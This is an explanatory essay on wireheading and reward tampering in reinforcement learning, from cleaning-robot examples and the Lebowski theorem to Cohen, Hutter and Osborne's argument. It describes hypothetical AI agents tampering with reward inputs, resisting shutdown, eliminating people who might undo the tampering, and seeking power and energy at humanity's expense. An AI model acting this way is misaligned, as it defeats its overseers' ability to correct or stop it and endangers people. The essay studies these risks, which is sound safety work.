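# Would an AI that tampers with its own inputs still need an accurate model of the world?

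## Reward, inputs and the ways an agent can tamper with them

In reinforcement learning, an AI program called the agent takes actions and receives a number, the reward, meant to reflect how well it is doing. Designers build or train the agent to collect a large total reward over time. The reward channel consists of the sensors, software and wiring that carry the reward to the agent. Wireheading means getting high reward by controlling that channel instead of doing the task.

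Researchers disagree about what a wireheaded agent would be like. Some think it would receive its maximum reward and take no interest in anything else, so its owner would lose a working machine and little more. Others think it would still have to understand its surroundings, because people, accidents or rivals could cut off the reward.

### The loop

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate several kinds of AI accident. A simpler version of that robot could have a camera that looks at the floor and a small program that counts the patches of dirt in each picture. The reward at each step is 10 minus the count, with a minimum of zero. The robot moves or mops (the action), the floor changes, the camera sends a new picture (the observation), the program turns the picture into a reward, and the cycle repeats.

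The standard mathematical model of an agent that acts for reward is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, and that state and the agent's action alone determine the probability of each possible next state. The agent picks actions to maximize the expected sum of rewards. The basic version assumes that the agent observes the full state. A robot with a camera has a harder problem because it receives only images, and from the kitchen it cannot see the corridor.

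*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes a predictive model as a probability distribution over future observations, given past observations, past actions and the plan the agent intends to follow. Such a model often keeps a running summary of the past, called a belief state. The robot's belief state might include "two patches in the corridor, ten minutes ago". To plan, the robot uses this world model to forecast the pictures that each candidate plan would produce, applies the dirt rule to those forecasts, adds up the rewards and chooses the plan with the highest total.

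Suppose the camera shows six patches and the robot looks ten steps ahead. If it does nothing, it collects 4 per step, for a total of 40. If it mops one patch per step, it collects 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and then 10 for each remaining step, for a total of 85. The robot could also fetch a photograph of a spotless floor from a drawer and tape it over the lens. That takes two steps at 4 each, followed by eight steps at 10, for a total of 88, so the robot tapes over its lens. If people keep walking mud in, the advantage of taping over mopping grows.

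The robot needed a good world model to find this plan because it had to predict where the photograph was and that the counter would register it as a floor. A cruder agent might find the trick by trial and error, and Everitt and colleagues leave open how much causal reasoning tampering requires. An accurate model is clearly useful before the robot applies the tape, so the argument is about whether it remains useful afterwards.

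### A clean floor or a clean picture

The photograph works because the robot's goal is about pictures. Amodei and colleagues explain why designers choose goals like this. The designers want a clean office, but the robot can only check for one through imperfect perception, so they reward it for not seeing messes, and it can then simply close its eyes. Amodei and colleagues add that there is always a rule over actions and observations that is equivalent to the true objective, but it is usually far too complicated to use.

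*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes the "inner" reward u(s), which is the true value of the state, from the reward the agent receives. The agent receives only r = d(u(s)), where d is a "self-delusion function" that depends on the state. If the robot has not tampered with anything, d leaves the inner reward unchanged, so a 4 is received as a 4. Once the robot has tampered, d returns 10 whatever the inner reward is.

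A second robot has the same world model but scores each plan by how clean the model predicts the *floor* will be. The photograph plan leaves six patches on the floor for all ten steps, so it scores 40. Mopping still scores 85, so the robot mops. The two robots make the same predictions about the tape, the lens and the dirt, and differ only in which part of the forecast is scored. Everitt and colleagues credit a proposal of this kind to the AI researcher Bill Hibbard, who suggested basing reward on the agent's beliefs about the world and using observations to keep those beliefs grounded. The proposal requires that the reward function interpret the beliefs correctly and that the observations at least sometimes reveal how the task is going.

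Wireheading also differs from exploiting a badly written rule. Amodei and colleagues point out that if the designers reward the robot for each mess it cleans up, it may make messes in order to clean them. If they reward it for the amount of bleach it uses, it may pour bleach down the drain. In both cases the reward channel still works. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) calls this reward gaming and reserves "reward tampering" for interference with the process that computes the reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) makes a similar distinction and argues that fixing gaming requires a better rule, while preventing wireheading requires an architecture in which the agent cannot come to control its reward.

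A robot that exploits its reward rule still has to act in the world to get reward. To spill soil and sweep it up again, it must know where the flowerpots are. Whether the robot needs to know anything becomes an open question only when its reward stops depending on the outside world.

### Three places to tamper

The simplest target is the reward number alone. The robot leaves the camera and the counter as they are and overwrites the number before receiving it. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of reinforcement-learning agents, includes a small grid where one tile lets the agent modify its sensors so that every reward reads as the largest number the program can use, about 10<sup>16</sup>. A cleaning robot that did the same could still see the floor, the door and a technician coming in. It would lose only the information the reward had carried, such as the three patches of dirt indicated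 by a reward of 7.

Taping a photograph over the lens replaces the whole camera image. The counter still counts correctly, but it counts what is in the photograph. The robot can no longer see the office, so it has to rely on its memory, its map, and touch sensors if someone fitted them. It can peel the photograph off to look around, but it loses some reward if the floor is dirty. Unless it looks, the technician can approach unseen. The "delusion box" of Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau is a general version of the photograph, an imagined device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them.

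How much this blindness hinders the agent depends on whether it and the reward function use the same observations. When they do, as Everitt and colleagues note, the agent has less reason to falsify them, since it may need the information to act. If the robot has a second camera for steering, it no longer has this reason to hold back, because it can tape over the dirt camera and still watch the door with the other.

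The third target is the step inside the robot that turns the world model's predictions into a forecast of reward. Suppose the robot edits it so that every plan is forecast to earn 10 per step. Mopping, doing nothing and letting the technician pull the plug would then all score 100. The camera and counter would still work, and the robot could find out as much as before, but nothing it learned could change how it ranked its plans. People still disagree about whether an agent would ever choose such an edit, since it would have to judge the edit using the forecasts it has beforehand.

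### Tampering with the function and tampering with its input

Everitt and colleagues sort tampering by which part of the reward process the agent interferes with. *Reward function tampering* means inappropriately influencing the program that computes reward, its output, or the human feedback that trains it. They give the example of a real bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use it to set the score directly. *RF-input tampering* (RF stands for reward function) means feeding the program false information about the world without changing the program itself. Their example is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to have arrived, and stops driving.

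Overwriting the robot's reward number is the first type of tampering, and taping over the lens is the second. Editing the forecast doesn't fit either type very well, because it changes how the agent plans but not the reward it actually receives.

The agent keeps acting in both of their gridworld examples, so the examples bear on whether a tampering agent still needs an accurate model of the world. In the first, the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and two parameters, each either −1 or +1, set the reward for a rock and for a diamond. The designers want only diamonds, but the agent can flip the parameters by standing on certain tiles. The best policy for a standard reward-maximizer is to set both to +1 and then collect both rocks and diamonds. Tampering raises the reward for rocks, but the agent still has to collect them to receive it, so it still needs to know where they are.

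In the second, the agent sees only four tiles and can add fake diamonds to its view, which Everitt and colleagues compare to taping little pictures to a camera lens. Its reward depends on the diamonds it sees in the goal area. It does best by covering all four tiles with fakes and then walking to the goal area, so it still has to know where it is going even though its view is falsified.

These small examples contain an exploit by design, so they show that tampering can increase reward, but not how often trained systems would tamper. Everitt and colleagues' more general results are also cautious. They use causal diagrams, which can prove that an incentive is absent but never that it is present, so they claim only that a standard agent "may" have an instrumental goal to tamper, meaning that tampering may serve it as a means to reward. They also note that an agent has no such reason to change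 its reward function if the function already assigns the maximum reward to every state.

Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Everitt and colleagues mention "wireheading" as a name for tampering with the reward program or its output, and they class input tampering as a special kind of gaming. In its broad sense, "wireheading" refers to the outcome, whichever part the agent tampers with.

### Rats and heroin users

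The word "wirehead" goes back to experiments on rats with electrodes in their brains. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, reported that electrical stimulation of certain parts of a rat's brain works as a reward. They found this by accident when an electrode missed its target and the rat kept returning to the corner of the box where it had received the current, according to Olds's 1956 account, which HedWeb's *James Olds* reproduces. The science fiction writer Larry Niven later wrote about "wireheads", people addicted to electrical stimulation of the brain, and AI researchers adopted the word.

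Experiments in which rats stimulated their own brains seem to strongly support the harmless view. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes rats that stopped wandering after two or three presses of the pedal and settled into one or two presses per second. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again. In the 1956 account, a rat that had gone 24 hours without food stopped at the point in a maze where it got the current and never went on to the mash. *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* cites later experiments in which rats chose stimulation over food even to the point of starvation. In that study, rats received continuous stimulation for up to six weeks without having to work for it, and their weight loss was temporary. The earlier rats may therefore have starved because they were busy pressing for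 stimulation, rather than because of the current itself.

Other results from the same laboratory suggest the opposite. Rats learned a maze to reach the pedal. Their first run of the day fell from over 100 seconds on day one to 12 seconds on day four, even though they received no stimulation beforehand to motivate them. They also crossed an electrified grid to reach the pedal, and tolerated more painful shocks than hungry rats would for food. A rat will therefore learn about its surroundings when the stimulation is some distance away. Its understanding was limited, though. When the experimenter switched off the current, the animal in the 1956 account pressed the lever about seven times and went to sleep.

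Human addicts stay active when the supply stops, rather than going to sleep. In *"Taking Care of Business" Updated*, Walters described committed daily heroin users who spent most of their time getting the money and connections they needed to maintain their habits, by hustling, borrowing, stealing and sometimes taking ordinary jobs. Their behavior looks much more like that of an agent that models the world to protect its reward. But addiction researchers dispute how much of drug seeking is planning and how much is habit, even in rats. *Punishment resistance for cocaine is associated with inflexible habits in rats* linked persistence under punishment to rigid habit, but some of the persistent rats pursued the drug in a goal-directed way.

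Either side can use the analogy, so neither should rely on it much. The rat had a pedal within reach and didn't know that an experimenter controlled the switch. The heroin user understands supply well but has never controlled it, and has to find the next dose. A wireheaded AI might have both the rat's easy access and the user's foresight, and neither case shows what would happen then.

Once an agent controls its reward, which accurate beliefs does it still have reason to want? Suppose the cleaning robot has covered its lens or fixed its reward number, and now collects a reward of 10 at every step. A true belief helps it get reward only if acting on that belief would bring more reward than acting without it. Knowing where the dirt is no longer helps, but knowing whether the technician is on the way might, if the robot's forecasts still register the loss of reward and it can do something about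 it.

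## The case that a self-rewarding AI is a harmless failure

The best-known statement of the harmless view is a half-joking tweet by the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach. It proposes what he called the Lebowski theorem, after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*, which holds that no superintelligent AI will "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". Bach was responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had imagined an AI whose only goal is to amass paperclips and which turns the Earth, then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, a blog post about the tweet, explains that this AI would foresee how long and difficult the project would be, and would alter itself so that it stopped caring about paperclips.

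Stanisław Lem had a similar idea in his 1971 novel *The Futurological Congress*, which the post quotes. A dim machine does what people tell it, while a clever one first works out whether it is easier to do the job or get out of it. One kind of shirker plays stupid so that people will leave it in peace, but even in this joke the machine has to know what its owners will believe.

Stated seriously, the argument runs as follows:

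1. An AI that could remake the world could also tamper with its own reward, because a counter or a camera is much easier to reach than a planet's worth of matter.
2. Tampering is quicker and surer. A plan to take over the world has many stages, and people may resist at any of them.
3. Tampering brings the maximum reward, so success in the world could not bring more.
4. Once the AI has the maximum, no action can improve on it. Nothing further is worth doing, and no fact is worth learning.

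The first two steps are strong because they apply to almost any catastrophe. Suppose designers reward an AI for the number of smiles its cameras record. It could cover the solar system with tiny smiling faces, but an AI capable of that could surely show the cameras pictures of smiles instead, or bribe an engineer to change the code.

Something similar happened to Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat built in the late 1970s to make discoveries in many fields. Eurisko could change its own goals and rules of thumb. Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014), quotes Lenat's account of leaving it on overnight and finding it "dead" the next morning. It had started to value making no errors as highly as making discoveries, and it could avoid errors by doing nothing. But another of its rules stayed active and took credit for other rules' success, by searching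 the system for highly rated rules and listing itself among those that had proposed them. To cheat this way, it had to find out which rules were doing well.

### Effort and reward

Bach's wording suggests an AI that dislikes work. A reward-maximizer wouldn't dislike work unless its designers made it do so. Effort would matter to it only when it used up time or resources or made failure more likely. The cleaning robot would choose a plan that took a thousand times as much work as taping over the lens if that plan earned a reward of 89 instead of 88. Many people also pursue goals that are far harder than getting drugs.

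Step 4 has a related gap. When the robot receives 10 at every step, all the plans that keep the reward at 10 tie for first place, including sitting still and bricking up the office door. Nothing in the robot's goal favors sitting still, and critics argue that even a small risk of losing the reward would favor bricking up the door to protect it.

The argument works better for other kinds of agent. An agent may well stop if its designers penalize every action, or if it accepts any plan that clears a fixed threshold. Ease also affects what a system learns, since a program that learns by trial and error tends to find simple tricks before elaborate plans.

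### The safety valve

In 2019, David Manheim offered a second version of the harmless view, based on how AI systems are trained. He assumed that superintelligence would come out of a training process, so a system would have to pass through lower levels of ability first. If it learns to hack its reward at one of those levels, it gains nothing by becoming more intelligent. Reward hacking would then act as a mild safety valve. Manheim concluded that machine learning would plausibly reach human level only if people prevented reward hacking too thoroughly, for example by making AI systems uninterested in tampering.

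This implies that moderate progress in safety research could be more dangerous than very little, because it would remove the early shortcuts without making the stronger systems safe. Manheim had moderate confidence in the argument as a whole and called this last part the most speculative.

Self-rewarding could keep an AI from becoming more capable even if the AI never decided anything. Reinforcement learning strengthens behavior that earned more reward than the alternatives, so if every attempt earns the maximum, the training algorithm has nothing to strengthen. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) argues that an agent that hijacks its reward function may never become superintelligent for a different reason, which is that it has no model of itself and so can't protect or improve its own hardware. This argument doesn't apply to an agent that does model itself.

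Recent experience counts against the simple argument that an AI will stop improving once it learns to cheat its reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) describes reward hacking as growing much worse and more sophisticated as developers scaled up reinforcement learning. Finding shortcuts evidently didn't stop these systems from becoming more capable. A defender of the argument could answer that a system that can fool one test still has other tasks to learn from, and that only full control of the reward would end its training. That is a fair answer, but it makes the argument much less useful for safety, because the argument would no longer cover partial shortcuts.

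### Passive designs and their replacements

An AI that has stopped working is no use to its builder, so critics of the safety valve reply that the builder would switch it off and try other designs until one kept working. This would eliminate the harmless cases and leave systems that don't tamper, or that tamper without becoming passive.

Yampolskiy reports that Lenat separated the code for Eurisko's reward from the code Eurisko could modify. He also expects competition among machines to limit wireheading, because machines that wirehead would stagnate while the others went on improving. A superintelligence without rivals would not face that pressure.

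Manheim answered that a system becomes superintelligent through training and doesn't start out that way. The builder's next design would also have to get past the easy shortcuts, and Manheim doubted that a system built without safety in mind would become more likely to gain intelligence than to find another shortcut. The critics pointed out that companies want AIs that do their jobs, so the companies will close the shortcuts whether or not safety researchers help. Manheim then presented the argument mainly as a point about priorities. Work on goals such as safer self-driving cars might do harm by speeding up the development of more capable systems, and people should consider that harm when choosing what to work on.

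The critics seem to have the stronger argument. Developers have good reason to fix a product that does nothing, but they can only fix the failures they notice. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, from 2026, describes a "ratchet" in which developers catch an AI subverting their control to get reward and train it to stop. Each round favors versions that are harder to catch. Passive AIs would be the easiest to catch, so even if many individual self-rewarding systems are harmless, that might offer little protection against the others.

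### Traps and containment

Some people have proposed using wireheading on purpose. A wireheading trap is an action that brings an AI far more reward than anything else it could do, but has little effect on the world. The action is very hard for an AI below a certain level of ability and easy above it. One suggestion is to reward the AI for carving a childish insult into Mount Everest in letters ten meters high. An AI that can't affect the physical world couldn't do this, but one with advanced nanotechnology could do it easily, and would then supposedly have no reason to do anything worse.

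In another version, the designers store the reward on a computer with no password, beside the AI. A clever enough AI could set its reward to infinity, then change a clock so that infinite time appears to have passed. Without the clock change, the AI might still expect a future and guard its reward against people.

A trap attractive enough to stop a powerful AI may also distract a weak one, which would waste time on hopeless attempts to reach Everest. One proposed repair is to make the AI ignore the trap until it becomes easy to trigger, and also assume that it will always ignore it. The person who suggested this did not know how to guarantee that assumption. Without it, the AI would avoid the trap, because triggering it would ruin its current plans. A different repair is to reward the AI for carving the insult and then shutting itself down. That might work, but the reward for shutting down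 would provide most of the safety, and the designers could have offered it without the mountain.

A 2026 containment proposal uses no designed trap. Its author expects any capable AI that reflects on itself to discover that an internal simulation delivers reward faster and more reliably than the outside world. The AI would then stop representing time as a sequence, which would leave it unable to plan or protect its future self. Its operators would know this had happened because the AI would stop responding to sequences of inputs. The author argues that a dangerous system could not fake this, since faking requires sequential processing. But the operators would see only that the system had stopped responding, and a system that is still planning can also stop responding.

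The author acknowledges a more basic problem: present computers have a clock but no experience of time to lose. Corrupting the clock would crash the machine, and making the AI care less about the future would still leave it running one step after another. That leaves a loop of high reward, and the author concedes that a system in such a loop still has every reason to preserve itself.

*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* proposes a more modest plan, in which the developers give the AI its reward before it tries to seize it. Suppose an AI would not give up a guaranteed reward of 1 for any gamble with more than a 1% chance of 0. The developers give it a reward of 1 after each task unless they catch it undermining their control, and they add a small bonus for good work. If the AI has no other unintended goals, it would try to take over only if it thought its chance of success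 was higher than about 0.99 times the chance that the developers would keep giving it the reward. If it is 90% sure that they will, it would need to think its chance of success was above about 89%.

This plan has acknowledged limits, since a vastly more powerful AI could pass that threshold and a satisfied one might put less effort into its work. The AI would also still need knowledge, because it benefits from judging correctly whether the developers will reward it and whether it could defeat them.

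### Agents that would refuse to tamper

All of this assumes that the AI would tamper if it could. The AI researchers Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that an advanced AI with goals about the world would refuse. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, imagines a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If its goal is to make the number in the register as large as possible, it can increase the number and stop playing. If its goal is to win games, changing the register achieves nothing. In a longer passage from Omohundro that Yampolskiy quotes, the robot uses its model of itself to predict that a version that changes the register would win fewer games, and it works hard to avoid becoming that version.

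In Yudkowsky's version, from *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he doesn't want to kill people now and can predict that the pill would make him more likely to do so.

Yampolskiy objects that Gandhi knows exactly what the pill does, whereas a real agent would have to predict the effects of changing itself. He argues that even if a superintelligence judged 99% of such changes correctly, it would make a mistake almost at once, because it would make trillions of decisions per second. This overstates the risk, since few of those decisions would be about self-modification, and an agent that knew it could be wrong could decline to modify itself. But the objection shows that refusing harmful changes depends on an accurate model of oneself.

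Defenders of the Lebowski argument reply that if designers reward a chess program according to a function that reports who won, they have no grounds for expecting it to adopt a richer idea of winning. The program might understand that it was cheating and have no reason to care. The defenders also see a tension in the opposing view. People who fear catastrophe think it is very hard to give an AI a goal that reliably excludes disaster, yet the argument that the program would refuse to cheat depends on giving it a goal of winning chess that reliably excludes every way of cheating. If designers could specify such a goal, they could presumably also tell the AI to avoid endangering anyone.

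The first part of the reply is right about an agent whose goal is the signal, and Omohundro already grants it in his register example. The second part is weaker. The rules of chess are short, while *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* argues that human values are complex and difficult to specify, so designers could get a chess goal right and still get human values wrong. A single failure could be enough for a catastrophe. Even for chess, though, designers would have to tie the goal to real games instead of a record of games, and Yampolskiy notes that it isn't obvious how to do this.

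Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, made part of the dispute precise. They studied agents that can rewrite their own utility function, the rule that scores outcomes, and compared three ways of evaluating such a change:

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with whatever function it will have by then.
- An *ignorant* agent uses its present function but overlooks how the change would affect its later behavior.
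- A *realistic* agent uses its present function and does predict its changed behavior.

Suppose the cleaning robot scores the floor itself and can instantly rewrite its scoring rule so that any floor scores 10. Mopping for ten steps is worth 85 under the present rule. A hedonistic robot uses the new rule to value the rewrite at 100, so it makes the change. A realistic robot predicts that it would stop mopping afterwards, scores the resulting dirty floor at 40 by its present rule, and leaves the rule alone. An ignorant robot expects to keep mopping and score 85 either way, so it might make the change by accident.

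The theorems show that this pattern holds in general. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ makes later steps count for less, a hedonistic agent that sets every score to 1 expects a total of 1 + γ + γ<sup>2</sup> + … = 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible. A realistic agent makes only changes that leave its behavior equally good by its original function.

The refusal result covers changes to the utility function but not to its inputs. Everitt and colleagues note that their realistic chess agent might still alter the chessboard program to report high reward. Likewise, a realistic robot whose goal is the camera's count would keep that goal and tape over the lens. Daniel Dewey, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, tries to prevent this with a utility function that accounts for how reliable the sensors are. The agent's history would contain evidence of the tampering, so the function would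 give little weight to the altered observations. This works only if designers get the function right.

An agent that refuses to tamper still needs an accurate model of the world, because its goal depends on what happens there. It isn't necessarily safe either. Omohundro expects his chess robot to resist anyone who tries to turn it off. Everitt and colleagues describe two possible outcomes for hedonistic agents that rewrite themselves. The agent may become indifferent to being shut down, as the Lebowski theorem suggests, or it may care only about surviving to keep its reward and become hard to stop. They leave open which conditions lead to each outcome.

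## The case that it would go on modelling the world to protect its reward

Everitt and colleagues left open whether a self-rewarding agent would become indifferent to shutdown or hard to stop. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would be very hard to stop. They argue that it would learn to tamper with its reward, then spend more and more resources making sure that nothing undoes the tampering. Both steps require accurate knowledge, though of different things.

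The claim covers only "sufficiently advanced" agents. Michael Cohen, the lead author, uses the phrase to mean an AI that could take over the world if it tried. He doesn't expect human-level AI to pose this danger, except by helping people build stronger AI.

### The box and the camera

Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that is always a correct measure of how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. Nobody knows how to build such a box, but imagining one sets aside the problem of badly written reward rules, such as rewarding a cleaning robot for the bleach it uses. The box measures exactly what people want, so if the agent still goes wrong, a better measure wouldn't have helped.

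The agent is a program on a computer and the box is somewhere else, so the designers point a camera at the box, run software that reads the digits in the picture, and pass the result to the agent as its reward. In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, a host asks why the designers don't just tell the agent to make the world better. Cohen answers that the program has only its actions and observations to work with, and that there is no clear way to turn a sentence into a rule for choosing actions. It might be possible, but he has seen no convincing proposal.

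The designers can't give the agent a finished world model either. They could do that for chess, where a short set of rules determines the effect of every move, but nobody has a comparable set of rules for the real world. So the agent has to learn from experience how its actions affect its reward.

Say it has been running for a year and the box has mostly shown about 0.6. Two hypotheses explain the rewards so far:

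- The *distal* hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box.
- The *proximal* hypothesis is that the reward equals the number the camera sees.

The box hypothesis is called distal because the box is far from the agent's own computation, and the camera hypothesis is called proximal because the camera's picture is nearer to it. Another proximal hypothesis is that the reward equals the number travelling down a particular wire. Nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, so the box and camera hypotheses both fit every reward the agent has received, and another year of the same would not show which is correct.

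The agent can test the distal hypothesis against the proximal one with an experiment. It writes a 1 on a sheet of paper and holds it between the box and the camera while the box still shows 0.6. The next reward will be 0.6 if the distal hypothesis is right and 1 if the proximal one is. The reward is 1, because the software reads whatever picture the camera sends, so the agent discards the distal hypothesis.

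The experiment could hardly have come out any other way. Wherever the agent interferes with the signal between the box and its own computation, its reward depends on the signal after that point. No such interference could make the reward follow the box and not the camera. If the agent altered the signal in the wire instead, it would refute the camera hypothesis too and be left with the hypothesis that reward follows the wire. Cohen and colleagues make the general point by distinguishing a message from what it refers to. People send a large reward to indicate that something in the world pleased them, but the agent may conclude that they were pleased by sending the reward, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

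The agent has correctly learned something about its reward. A less accurate agent that still believed its reward came from the box would have been better for everyone else.

One of the podcast's hosts suggests teaching the agent that the paper doesn't count. During training, the designers could hold up sheets of paper and press a button to cancel the reward each time. But this training would also fit a slightly longer proximal hypothesis, that the reward equals what the camera sees as long as nobody is pressing the button. An agent that adopted this hypothesis would have a reason to keep people away from the button. Cohen thinks that enough such complications might make the proximal hypothesis too cumbersome for the agent ever to consider, and would like someone to investigate this.

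The same ambiguity arises without any reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent watches what people do, infers what they were trying to achieve, and pursues that. It might infer that they were trying to live well. But their recorded actions also reliably put records of human-like actions into the agent's computer, and the agent might mistake that effect for the goal. It would then have reason to seek control of the machine that stores the records. Cohen grants that an agent might find this version less believable from the start.

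### The assumptions

Cohen and colleagues rest their argument on six assumptions, which in slightly simplified form are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent will be at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about how its unknown environment works.
2. An advanced agent that plans under uncertainty will probably understand the costs and benefits of learning, and act rationally on that understanding.
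3. An advanced agent probably won't have a large built-in bias toward the distal hypothesis and against the proximal one.
4. By the lights of both hypotheses, an experiment to tell them apart costs little.
5. If nobody can find a theoretical argument that some achievement is impossible, an agent with a rich enough range of actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less than optimal opponent in a game, if winning is possible.

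Assumptions 1 to 4 are supposed to imply that the agent would tamper, and assumptions 5 and 6 that a tampering agent would cause a catastrophe.

Under Assumption 1, the agent will think of the proximal hypothesis, because people can think of it and the agent is at least as good at forming hypotheses. Cohen's supporting example is an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, fifty times each. To do well, it has to spend the early rounds of each game forming and testing ideas about what earns points. Some researchers deny that training would produce an agent that pursues reward at all, even if it fully understood where reward came from. Both halves of the argument depend on how that separate dispute is resolved.

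Assumption 2 gives the agent a reason to run the experiment. As an invented example, suppose the agent can raise its reward from 0.6 to 1 per step if the proximal hypothesis is true. If it gives that hypothesis only one chance in a thousand but expects to act for another million steps, the expected gain from finding out is 0.001 × 0.4 × 1,000,000 = 400, so it should run the experiment even if that means giving up considerable reward. If it counts only the next five steps, the expected gain is 0.002 and the experiment is hardly worth running. This is why designers who want to avoid the problem often propose myopic agents.

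Assumption 3 is needed because an agent that started out giving the proximal hypothesis one chance in a billion would have an expected gain of only 0.0004 over a million steps. Cohen thinks a pure chess program might be like this. "The world is a chessboard and winning brings reward" is a far simpler theory than one that includes the Earth, a computer simulating chess on it, and a memory cell that records who won. A program that has only seen chessboards would have no reason to take the more complex theory seriously.

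Agents that do useful work in the world have to understand computers and cameras anyway, so the proximal hypothesis adds little to what they already represent. Cohen also expected developers to build advanced agents on top of pretrained models of the world. Developers now routinely build agents on pretrained language models, which have learned from a great deal of text about sensors, software and reinforcement learning. Assumption 3 looks more plausible for these systems than for a chess program.

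An agent with that background might not need to hold up the paper. If it knows that a camera feeds its reward, it can predict the result of the experiment without running it. This helps the argument, because Assumption 4 is the hardest of the first four to judge. Holding up a 1 seems to sacrifice almost no reward, since the reward would stay at 0.6 under the distal hypothesis and rise under the proximal one. But an operator who saw the agent do it might switch it off. Cohen answers that saying no experiment has so little downside means ruling out an enormous number of possible experiments, and that anyone who says this about a brilliant agent has to show why it holds in that setting. That is a reasonable burden of proof, though the answer includes no estimate of how often the operators could meet it.

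### When the agent cannot run the test

Cohen later pointed out that the argument also needs the experiment to be possible, which the list of assumptions leaves out. For some agents it isn't possible. Suppose an agent stops receiving rewards at some point, knows this, and from then on tries to maximize the reward it would have received. It can hold up the paper, but it will never see a result. Cohen includes this case in Assumption 4 by treating an impossible experiment as infinitely expensive, and admits that this is a technicality.

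This agent would remain uncertain. If it thought both hypotheses were reasonably likely, its best plan would be to put a 1 in front of the camera and guard it, while also working to raise the number on the box. Because rewards range only from 0 to 1, neither aim would overwhelm the other. Unlike the agent that ran the experiment, it would still have a reason to learn how the world was going, because the number on the box might determine its reward.

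Cohen doubts that, outside simple settings, designers could build an agent that cares about the box in the first place, as the second cleaning robot cared about the floor when it scored its plans by the floor's predicted state. Designers would have to identify the floor inside the agent's world model, which Cohen believes they could do only if they had written the model themselves. An agent that learns its own model also has to learn which part of the model its goal refers to, so it again has to consider both hypotheses.

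### Guarding the paper

The agent now has a sheet of paper in front of its camera and gets a reward of 1 at every step. Cohen and colleagues argue, contrary to the harmless view, that it still has something worth doing, because it maximizes reward over its whole future and the paper might not stay in place.

The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a public summary of the work, gives the example of an agent whose camera looks for smiling people. The agent glues a photograph of a smile onto the camera and becomes hooked on the result, like a heroin addict. But unlike heroin, a high reward gives the agent no reason to think less clearly. It still chooses effective actions, which might include eliminating anyone who could take the photograph down.

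In The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter name asteroids and cosmic rays as dangers, as well as people, and claim that the agent can always use more energy to reduce the risk that something damages the camera. It would therefore never have a reason to stop seeking energy, and would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth, including what they need to grow food. Assumption 6 implies that the agent would win this competition.

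The idea that an AI could always seek more certainty predates this argument. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's guide to part of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes an AI whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. After it has apparently made them, it can still become a little more certain that there are ten, and by its own standard that is always better than stopping. Bostrom called the general pattern *infrastructure profusion*, meaning that an AI turns most resources into infrastructure for its goal at humanity's expense. His examples included a wireheading AI, which makes the book a direct precursor of the argument by Cohen and colleagues.

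The same guide quotes an objection from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks that people who fear AI takeovers project the psychology of dominant males onto intelligence. Pinker argues that being smart is different from wanting something, and that the urge to dominate comes from natural selection in one species of primate. His objection doesn't apply to the agent with the camera, which has no urge to dominate and would seek power only to protect the paper. Pinker's general point still matters, though, because this argument about seeking power doesn't apply to an intelligent AI with no long-term goal.

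On Hear This Idea, one of the hosts suggests that the agent could stay at maximum reward more easily by sealing itself in a room with its sheet of paper and letting no one in. Cohen asks what happens if a comet comes. If building a comet defense would cut the chance of losing the reward over the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million, the agent builds it. The energy this uses doesn't count against the plan unless the designers penalized energy use. Whether such tiny gains could outweigh the dangers of pursuing them depends on the agent's odds, which Cohen doesn't work out here.

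The host then points out that an agent able to deflect comets could surely edit its own code, which sounds much easier. Cohen replies that the edit wouldn't be enough, because an agent that set the memory cell holding its reward to the maximum would still predict that people might find out and shut the computer down the next day. It would also have to secure the computer, and doing both could be optimal. The host also suggests that the agent could erase its memory of the times it went unrewarded. Cohen answers that no world model consistent with the agent's experience would predict more reward from doing so.

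Cohen has another reason for expecting the agent to leave its own code alone. An agent whose future is almost certainly secure should avoid doing things nobody has ever done before, and taking its own computer apart might go wrong. This is sensible, but it also counts against trying to take over the world, which Cohen expects the agent to do. Nobody has ever done that either, and the agent might fail and lose everything. Cohen could reply that an agent within people's reach doesn't yet have a secure future to risk. Then its choice depends on whether quiet tampering or open conflict is more likely to end its reward, and it can't compare those risks without knowing a good deal about the people involved.

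### What it would have to know about people

Cohen expects people to switch the agent off as soon as they notice something wrong, so a plan that worries them before it succeeds is a poor way to earn long-term reward. The agent therefore has to predict what people will notice, what will worry them and how fast they can react.

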